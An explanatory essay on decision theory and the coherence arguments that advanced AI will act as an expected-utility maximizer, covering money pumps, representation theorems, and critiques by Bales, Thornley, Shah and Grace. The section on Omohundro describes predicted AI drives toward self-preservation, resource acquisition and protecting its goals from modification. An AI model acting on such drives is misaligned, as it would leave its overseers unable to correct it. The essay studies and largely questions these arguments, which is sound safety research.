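# Coherence arguments for goal-directed AI when agents are unaware of some possibilities

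## Preferences, expected utility and money pumps

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or else risk losses it could have avoided. Writers on AI safety have used such arguments to predict that advanced AI will be goal-directed, mostly with an agent in mind that can list every possibility that matters to it before it chooses. How much of the prediction still holds if some possibilities have never occurred to the agent?

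Coherence arguments draw on decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires should together determine its choices. Decision theorists developed it with people in mind and had worked out most of the parts that matter for AI by the 1950s.

### Acts, states and consequences

Decision theory starts from an agent's comparisons, where A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold, and has a preferential gap when neither holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains an agent's choices, while many economists take it to be only a disposition to choose. People who want to forecast AI behavior have a reason to favor the economists'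 reading, and *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) adopts it for that purpose.

Most choices involve uncertainty, and decision theorists describe them using states, acts and consequences. A state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control. An act is something the agent can choose, and it leads to a consequence, or outcome, in each state. For example, someone might be deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk. The states are rain and no rain. Walking without the umbrella leads to a soaking if it rains and a very pleasant stroll if it doesn't, while walking with it leads to a fairly pleasant stroll either way.

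The expected utility of an act a is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

Cr(s) is the agent's credence in state s, meaning its degree of belief that s is the actual state. U assigns each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. Suppose the walker gives the very pleasant stroll a utility of 10, the fairly pleasant one 6 and the soaking 0, and has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. If the credence in rain rises to 0.5, the expected utility of leaving it drops to 5 and the walker should take it. The sum runs over every state, so calculating it requires a full list of the states.

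Utilities can be measured using lotteries, which are options with fixed probabilities for their outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure the utility of Bangkok, we adjust the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveler is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is then 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The two scales carry the same information, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

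### What the axioms prove

This method of measurement assumes that the traveler values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern offered a reason to do so by showing that the expected utility rule follows from four conditions that concern only preferences over lotteries. In the list below, which follows Bales, pA + (1−p)C stands for a lottery with probability p of A and probability 1−p of C, and p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

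1. Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two options.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences line up in an order, as heights do.
3. Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p. Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
4. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are a p and a q such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. The agent will give up B to gamble on A if the risk of C is small enough, and will refuse the gamble if the risk is large enough.

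Each of these axioms has its doubters. Completeness requires an agent to be able to rank teaching two more people to read against letting two more people live to sixty, and it is far from obvious that an agent must be able to do so. On the economists' reading of preference, completeness follows almost automatically, provided the agent always has to choose something, but on the philosophers' reading it needs an argument. Continuity seems to imply that there is some chance of death you would accept for $10. That can sound monstrous, but most people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

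Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many of the same people now choose the gamble with the $2,500 prize. The two problems differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first problem and nothing under both options in the second. Independence implies that this difference should not matter, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money can give both choices the higher expected utility. Many people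 keep their choices even after they see this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, the agent has L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. This is a representation theorem, in which u is constructed from the preferences, so the agent need not have u written down anywhere. The theorem is not about losses or exploitation. It requires a fixed set of outcomes but does not restrict what they are. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using whole trajectories, which are complete histories of what the world and the agent do.

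Its probabilities also come from outside, as they do in a casino. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she has to judge for herself how far they apply to today. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), though he put limits on where his theory applies. He derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences over acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function which, together with a utility function, represents those preferences as maximizing expected utility.

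Preferences can reveal beliefs. If someone strictly prefers a bet that gives a prize on heads to one that gives the same prize on tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. Savage extended this idea to every event, but his approach requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These include "acts" that nobody could perform, such as one that brings a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Savage's axioms also include completeness and transitivity, with the sure-thing principle in place of independence.

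### Pumping money from a cycle

An agent might not care whether its preferences satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are meant to show how violating the axioms can harm such an agent. A money pump is a series of choices, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent worse off than it could have been without paying anything.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a professor who has three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank brings more prestige for only slightly less money, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original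 contract, is $60 poorer, and has the same reasons to make the trades again.

The dean can charge these fees because someone who strictly prefers C to A should normally be willing to pay some sum, perhaps tiny, to have C instead. The dean can't take money from an agent that would never pay anything for what it prefers, but it is hard to see in what sense such an agent prefers one thing to another.

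The story is weak as it stands, as Gustafsson admits, because the professor treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the professor knows exactly three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the trading. The professor would pay to trade B for A, so trading C for B means ending up with A and $60 less. The professor will therefore stop at C, having paid $20 once for a contract that is preferable to A.

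This kind of foresight fails if the offers come in a different order. Suppose the dean first offers to end the discussion and leave the professor with A for $20. If the professor declines, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B, and if the professor declines again, a free swap of A for C. The professor knows this and reasons backward. At the last offer, the professor would take C over A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A minus $20 and B, and the professor prefers A minus $20. So the professor pays $20 to keep A, despite knowing that declining every offer would keep it for free.

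The argument needs that last condition because you can lose money to someone who knows more than you do even if nothing is wrong with your preferences. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. He also holds the agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last.

The professor has followed a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Refusing every offer would have left the professor with the same contract and more money. Gustafsson says it does not matter how likely anyone is to meet such a dean, because the argument concerns the structure of the preferences, and whether an agent is rational should not depend on its luck. This is a reasonable requirement for a theory of rationality, but it is less useful for predicting how an AI system will behave, because a system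 could keep a fault that nothing in its surroundings ever exploits. A preference cycle violates only transitivity, so each of the other axioms needs its own argument.

The counterpart to a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has a credence of 0.51 in both a proposition and its negation. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true, and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to get $1. In general, betting odds that violate the axioms of probability always allow a Dutch book. Conversely, odds that satisfy the axioms never do, given some restrictions on the bets.

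The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on the subject covers the obvious replies, which are that an agent can refuse to bet and that a bookmaker who took the other side of both bets would give the agent a certain profit of two cents. Even where the argument works, it constrains only credences, so an agent whose credences obey every axiom of probability can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

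### Calculating, acting as if, and having goals

Someone who predicts that an AI system will maximize expected utility may mean that it contains a credence function and a utility function, computes the expected utility of each available act and picks the act with the highest. This is the strongest version of the prediction and the hardest to believe literally. As Levine notes, exact updating of beliefs takes a great deal of computation, and the number of possible histories to weigh grows exponentially.

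A weaker claim is that the system acts as if it did the calculation, however it works inside. The representation theorems support this claim for any agent that satisfies the axioms. Bales settles for it, arguing that the inner workings make no difference for prediction.

Calling the system goal-directed is a different claim from either of these. It means that the system reliably chooses whatever makes certain outcomes more likely, across varied circumstances. The definition requires varied circumstances because a system can bring about an outcome in some circumstances and its opposite in others. A thermostat connected to a heater keeps a room warm, but if you connect it to an air conditioner instead, as Levine suggests, it responds to every drop in temperature with more cold air.

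An agent can also act as if it maximizes expected utility without having a goal in this sense. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. If we assign utility 1 to the exact twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else, the creature maximizes expected utility. A utility function like this can be constructed for any behavior. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has used this point to argue against coherence arguments.

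Grace thinks the trick proves less than it seems to, because inventing a utility function for a creature does not show that the creature has those preferences. Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. The program may have preferred exactly that sequence of purchases. But if the mechanisms that drive it favor better memberships and more money, and only weigh them differently from one offer to the next, then it has followed a dominated strategy by its own standards. How much the trick proves therefore depends largely on whether "preferences" means something inside the agent or only a summary of its choices.

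*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better an observer can predict its behavior by supposing that it pursues a given utility function, with more or less skill, than by supposing that it acts at random. In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as predictable from where the cheese is. The twitching creature gets the highest possible score if the observer considers the utility function tailored to its behavior. The measure therefore depends on which utility functions the observer is prepared to consider, and whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively remains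 an open question. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that it can't be, either from behavior or from a model's internal states.

Behavior is also an uncertain guide to the goals of an agent that is unaware of some possibilities. An agent may fail to reach an outcome because it does not care about it, or because its picture of the world is wrong or incomplete. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that gaps between an agent's picture of the world and the world itself strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals. The paper therefore evaluates an agent's actions against both the agent's beliefs and the facts.

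## The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Philosophers built money pumps to show what rationality requires of people. In a 2007 lecture, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro 2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the same idea to predict what self-improving AI systems would be like. These are programs that have models of their own code and hardware and can change any part of themselves to perform better. Nobody had built one, but Omohundro thought economics already described how it would behave. He said that an agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit". A self-improving system has a reason to remove whatever causes such losses, so it should come ever closer to the rational agent of economic theory.

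*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) contains a fuller version of the argument, in which self-improvement also gives a system drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) also predicts that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification. The argument matters to people who worry about AI because a system that protects its goals and gathers resources would be hard to correct. But as *AI prediction case study 5* points out, the theorem does not directly imply that anything will drive an AI to become a maximizer. An agent might be vulnerable to a loss that it never encounters or never gets around to preventing.

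The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument from 2015 onward, partly in articles for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an agent has circular preferences among slices of pizza and pays a cent to go round the circle. The cent can stand for the time it takes to move the slices, which the agent loses without anyone else gaining it. The article credits Omohundro with a neater example, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. This version of the argument works even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent, as long as the agent keeps having to choose.

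Yudkowsky also argued that people should not expect to catch a much smarter system being incoherent, because the system could spot any flaw they could and would presumably have fixed it already. Levine still gives a version of the coherence argument in 2026, in which competition selects against agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into training from the start.

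### Three premises

Bales put the argument into a form precise enough to check. It has three premises:

1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it would accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness: knowing that advanced AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

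Exploitability and avoidance together imply that advanced AI will satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that it will act as if it maximizes expected utility. That conclusion does not depend on informativeness, but a model of AI behavior would be of little use if we could never use it to predict what AI will do. Bales rejects all three premises as they stand and looks for weaker replacements.

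### One penny to avoid any risk at all

Exploitability fails, or at least lacks support, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Bales works through the nearest thing to one, which comes from Gustafsson. Suppose an agent has A ≻ B ≻ C but will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. C might be a disaster, and A and B two pleasant outcomes. Let A⁻ be A minus one penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. By transitivity,

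A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ pA + (1−p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

If the agent has the gamble and is offered A⁻ in exchange, it accepts. If the gamble carried a 10 percent risk of C, the agent has paid a penny to remove that risk. It would pay the same amount to remove a risk of one in a trillion.

This is strange, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because an agent that kept the gamble might have ended up with C. Paying the penny removed that risk. Bales calls the agent quasi-exploited and doubts that advanced AI would need to avoid this. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and it would then pay some fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. A swindler who promised such an AI infinite value for £100 would still have trouble profiting, because the AI would have to consider whether spending the £100 elsewhere would do more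 for its goal, given that the swindler may well be lying.

The argument can work without continuity. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have had models of agents that violate it, in which an agent has a ranked series of utilities and consults a lower one only to break ties in those above it. Bales worries that the fewer axioms we keep, the less we may be able to learn about behavior from the model. We could also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that no money pump supports it. Violating continuity does not make an agent less goal-directed, since an agent that will pay to avoid even the tiniest chance of C is single-mindedly trying to avoid C.

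### What it costs to be unexploitable

The argument that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable starts from the pressure to make AI more capable. Developers work hard to improve their systems, customers and investors drop the less capable ones, and AI systems help build their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this pressure should tend to make systems less exploitable.

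Bales points out that company boards also face fierce competition, and many of them decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks Z above X above Y, Bob ranks X above Y above Z, and Carol ranks Y above Z above X. Each member's preferences are transitive, but the board will vote two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X, so it has the same kind of cycle as the professor with three contracts. Companies still use majority voting despite these cycles, presumably because hardly anyone exploits them or because the advantages of voting outweigh the losses.

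Greater intelligence might even make an agent less likely to satisfy the axioms. Psychologists have observed that many animals come closer to satisfying them than humans do. An agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent, and it may find inconsistencies harder to notice.

Being unexploitable may also benefit an AI less than it seems to. To pump money from an AI, you have to know its preferences and be able to supply what it wants. If it has circular preferences involving a rare mineral, for example, you need to obtain the mineral. Most people who take advantage of others use different methods. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and governments make threats. An agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom can still be exploited in all of these ways.

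Against these limited benefits Bales sets three costs:

- Developers could spend the same effort on something else. Teaching an AI more about financial markets might save it more money than tidying up its preferences.
- Maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes states finely enough. An agent that merely acts as if it maximizes doesn't escape this, because to be disposed to make the right choice in every case it must somehow have solved the same problem.
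- An AI with cyclic preferences may not want a successor without them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the only way to make its successor transitive is to have the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse.

The taxi rides are a partial reply to the point about exploiters, since the passenger wastes time even if nobody is trying to profit. Bales accepts that an agent can lose in this way, but thinks this only gives it reason to avoid being vulnerable to losses that ordinary events are likely to cause. The agent also needs less computation if it only approximates maximization, or maximizes only in situations it often meets. And enough work on a system might improve its preferences and its knowledge of markets together.

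Bales settles on a weaker premise, that development will push advanced AI toward being unexploitable, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is much easier to believe, but it supports a prediction only about the direction in which AI will move, not where it will end up. The prediction is also weakest for unfamiliar situations. As Bales notes, developers apply most of their effort in a training environment, so we might expect a system to be most coherent in situations that resemble its training.

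### Any behavior fits some utility function

Rohin Shah's objection would apply even to a perfectly coherent AI. We can construct a utility function that fits any agent's behavior, as we did for the twitching creature, so learning that an agent maximizes some utility function does not rule out any behavior.

The same approach can make what looks like a money pump consistent with maximizing expected utility. In Bales's example, an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences seem circular, but it may assign more utility to a banana than to an apple at time 1, more to a carrot than to a banana at time 2, and more to an apple than to a carrot at time 3. If so, it got what it wanted at every step, for three pennies in total.

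Shah also makes the point by imagining an AI that can predict the future perfectly. It never faces a lottery, so most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't apply, and little remains except transitivity. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too, but it is hard to see how transitivity could imply a danger to humanity. Shah does think people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but for other reasons, such as their wanting systems that pursue goals for them.

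Bales concludes that the prediction is informative only if we restrict the utility functions an AI might have. We might expect simple ones, because they are easier to compute with, or study what current training methods tend to produce. We would also have to restrict the AI's credences, since with strange enough beliefs almost any action can serve almost any goal. These suggestions are sensible, but they take away much of the argument's appeal, because it seemed that we could make a forecast from almost no assumptions and now we need to know a good deal about an AI first.

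Grace thinks the objection addresses the wrong question. Coherence may not rule out any behavior, but it can make some behaviors more likely than others. An agent with conflicting preferences has an incentive to reform them. People who create agents have an incentive to make them less conflicted, and selection processes can favor less conflicted agents. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones.

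Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it makes its preferences coherent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting to trade for red and blue balls in one exact sequence, or wanting something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. It will want roughly what it wanted before but waste less in pursuing it, and an agent that wastes less changes the world more in the direction it prefers. Grace compares the incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, each undoing some of the last one's work. Grace therefore expects pressure toward coherence to also push agents toward goal-directedness.

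Grace cautions that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that it has not stopped humans from making Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. The arguments do not obviously apply to a system with nothing inside it that resembles preferences, though its owner's preferences might exert a similar pressure. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The two of you together could have done better, so you have a reason to change the AI.

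This seems to me the best available answer to Shah, but the creature in the example cared about balls from the start. Coherence can sharpen goals an agent already has, but something else has to supply them. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, though Levine warns that an agent trained to maximize a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

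### Are there any coherence theorems?

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* says such theorems broadly show that an agent is following a dominated strategy if we can't view its behavior as fitting a consistent preference ordering. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems people cite in support of this and argued that none of them shows that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility.

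The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey are representation theorems, which are not about losses. Dutch book arguments constrain only credences. According to Cox's theorem, which is also about beliefs, degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities.

The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting this argument. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent has observed. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated by any other if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without such preferences will lose anything.

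Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which set out to derive expected utility maximization from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. The derivation leaves out the continuity and completeness axioms. Without completeness, an agent can violate transitivity without having cyclic preferences. It might find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but have a preferential gap between A and C. A money pump that exploits cycles will not work on this agent. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticizes Omohundro, wrongly credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with proving that any decision process other than expected utility maximization is exploitable.

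Several readers complained that Thornley's conclusion depended on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem". They used the term more loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behavior must be consistent in some respect. Shah added that anyone who puts a theorem into ordinary English leaves out some of its conditions, and offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said didn't exist. Suppose that for any two possible worlds there is an amount of money the agent would pay to switch from one to the other, with a negative amount meaning that the agent would have to be paid. Suppose also that no series of switches brings the agent back to where it started with less money. Then if the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it would demand money to go from 3 to 1, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump.

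Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, and expected utility maximization requires far more than that. Yudkowsky proposed combining the complete class theorem with money pumps for transitivity and completeness, though Thornley holds that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a policy that defeats any money pump for completeness. Whether that policy works matters much more than what to call these results. Both sides can agree that the complete class theorem assumes completeness and that completeness therefore needs a separate justification.

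*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell 2024) gives a result that doesn't involve money or trades. Time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step the agent chooses an action, which together with the current state of the world determines the next state with certainty. The agent's policy can depend on the time and the current state. Only the state at time T has value.

Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in a single step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in state 1, it finishes there even though it could have finished anywhere, so the policy can be optimal only if no final state is worth more than state 1. The same reasoning applies to every other state, so they must all be worth the same, which makes every policy optimal. Staying put is therefore not the best way to pursue any goal that favors some final states over others.

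To generalize this, we can work backward from the end. The value of being in state S at time t is the highest value that the agent can reach in one more step:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t+1), taken over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S.

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose an optimal policy picks A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same time step. Then A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from each of them. A policy cannot serve any real goal exactly when such inconsistencies link all the final states together.

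The theorem avoids the triviality objection because it assigns value only to the final state. If we could also reward whatever the policy does at each step, every policy would be optimal for something. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence arguments are informative about agents that act now to influence something far off. They also expect the result to extend to agents that are only approximately optimal.

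Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem leaves a lot out. The proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, and the theorem does not derive the agent's credences. It also does not show that an agent who stays put suffers a loss. If that agent has a preferential gap between every two states, it gives up nothing it prefers by staying. Wentworth and Lorell would answer that coherence is about the preferences an agent reveals in its choices, whatever other preferences it may have. That is a reasonable position for predicting behavior, but it means that a "loss" is no longer a loss by the agent's own standards.

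### What the argument takes for granted

All the objections so far apply to agents that can list every possibility that matters. The argument also makes four assumptions that are easy to overlook: that the agent ranks all prospects, knows what choices it will face, keeps the same preferences as it learns, and assigns utilities to a fixed list of outcomes. The taxi passenger example illustrates each assumption.

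The passenger has a preference between any two of the three cities. If the passenger instead had a preferential gap between San Francisco and San Jose, they could refuse the ride that completes the cycle without acting against any preference. Shah's theorem implicitly assumes a ranking by giving the agent a price for every switch, and the complete class theorem assumes one explicitly.

Gustafsson also requires that the agent in a money pump know the whole set-up in advance. A passenger who pays to go to Berkeley, unaware that a taxi to San Jose will be waiting there, may end up paying for two rides when one would have been enough. This wastes money, but under this requirement it doesn't count as a money pump.

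Now suppose the passenger reaches Berkeley, finds it unbearably noisy and pays to go straight back. The passenger's preferences changed after learning about the noise. The return trip looks like the start of a cycle to an observer, but the money pump argument doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences change between offers.

Finally, the passenger chooses among three cities and knows what they are. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect as an assignment of probabilities to such outcomes. A passenger who has never heard of Oakland lacks some of these descriptions. After learning that Oakland exists, the passenger will have to decide what utility to assign to being there, and the old utilities for the other three cities do not determine it.

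## Small worlds and large worlds

The taxi passenger who had never heard of Oakland had an incomplete list of cities. Savage knew that his theory also depended on a list of possibilities. In an early example in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), five good eggs are already in a bowl for an omelet, and you have to decide whether to break a sixth straight into it, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The sixth egg is either good or rotten, so there are two states. If you also don't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage says you use four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. He thought it obvious that this method works in general. It works for any doubt you already have, but you can't divide a state by a question that has never occurred to you.

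### Two proverbs

Savage also treats a series of decisions as a single decision. You choose a whole plan in advance, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it turns out to be rotten. His proverb for this approach is "Look before you leap", which he contrasts with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the approach means considering every possible policy for the rest of your life, in every detail, and choosing one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody can do anything remotely like it, even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess.

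Savage still based his theory on the first proverb, "look before you leap." He argued that when people cross a bridge as they come to it, they confine their attention to a problem small enough for them to follow that proverb. He called such a problem a small world. He couldn't give criteria for selecting small worlds, and believed that the selection might always be a matter of judgment and experience. So an agent that follows his theory perfectly still needs some other ability to pick a good small world.

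*The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) describes a large world as one in which you do not know or anticipate everything that might be relevant. Planning a picnic is a large-world problem by this definition, because you may never have thought of the thing that will ruin it. Chess is a small world, although a vast one, because a player knows all the rules and could list every position given enough time. Greater capability clearly helps an AI deal with a vast small world, since computers beat the best human chess players long ago without working out a complete plan for the game. This does not settle whether greater capability would also remove the difficulty of unanticipated possibilities.

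### When a prize is also a gamble

Savage returned to small worlds later in the book with the case of Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Owning the convertible is a gamble, although it is natural to treat all three options as certain outcomes. The convertible will be much more fun if Jones manages to arrange a long vacation somewhere warm, and Jones would regret buying either car if a relative fell ill and money ran short. Savage concluded that a consequence in a small world is really an act in a more detailed one, which he called the grand world.

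He then asked when a small world represents the grand world faithfully. By his definition, the agent ranks the options in a small world exactly as it would rank them in the grand world, so the two rankings can't disagree. He also proved that the utilities match whenever the small world satisfies his axioms. The probabilities, however, may not. Suppose an observer infers Jones's credence in some event B from bets that pay a better prize h or a worse prize g. The observer will arrive at

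Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P(B) is Jones's real credence in B, E(h − g) is how much more Jones expects h to be worth than g, and E(h − g | B) is the same difference if B is true.

For example, suppose h is the convertible, g is no car, and B is a dry summer, which Jones thinks is as likely as not. The convertible is worth 3 units more than no car in a dry summer but only 1 unit more in a wet one, so the average difference is 2. Then Q(B) = 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. Jones would much rather have a ticket that wins the convertible in a dry summer than one that wins it in a wet summer. An observer who assumes that a convertible is worth the same in any weather will wrongly conclude that Jones is 75 percent confident of a dry summer. Jones's bets look consistent, so the observer can't detect the mistake from them. Anyone who tries to infer an AI system's beliefs from its choices faces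 the same problem.

Savage thought the danger of being misled in this way was "remote", but he saw the lack of a practical test for it as "ground for caution". To check that the probabilities match, you would need the grand world that the small world was supposed to replace. He was most comfortable with lotteries, because the number on a ticket normally has nothing to do with how much the winner will enjoy the prize.

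### A ranking that reverses

Savage could stipulate that the two rankings agree because he imagined an agent that already had a ranking for the grand world. An agent that has only its small world has no such guarantee. Suppose it is choosing between A, which pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, and B, which pays 4 for sure, where the payments are in units of utility. Then

EU(A) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

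and the agent chooses A. Now suppose that a finer description divides the good state in two. With a chance of 0.3, the good state really does pay 10, but with a chance of 0.7 it pays −10. The good state is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4, so

EU(A) = 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −2,

and the agent should choose B.

Steele and Stefánsson describe a decision with this structure in *Beyond Uncertainty*. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, by releasing a moth that may eat it. She considers two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. It does not occur to her that the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest. The state she considers good therefore includes both a success and a disaster, which she has not distinguished. In the Australian episode that inspired the example, the moth eradicated the cactus, but some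 other introductions of this kind ended badly.

Both rankings in the numerical example are coherent, so coherence does not determine which description the agent should use. Each ranking orders the options by expected utility under its own description and therefore satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Choosing A is not dominated under either description, since A sometimes yields 10 and B never yields more than 4.

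A finer description can lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose that half of the cases marked −10 are in fact worth 30. Those cases then average 10, the good state is again worth 10, and A beats B by 5 to 4, as it did at the start. An agent that stopped at the second description would have done worse than one that stopped at the first. More detail will usually help if it is correct and doesn't take too much work to find, but those are conditions on accuracy and effort, which the axioms don't cover.

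### Being consistent and being right

The statistician Glenn Shafer argued more generally in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that people construct their probabilities and preferences along with their small worlds. An expected utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. In the example's first description, A is compared to a coin toss for 10, and in the second, to a much worse gamble. Calculating both expected utilities correctly doesn't help the agent decide which comparison is closer to its situation.

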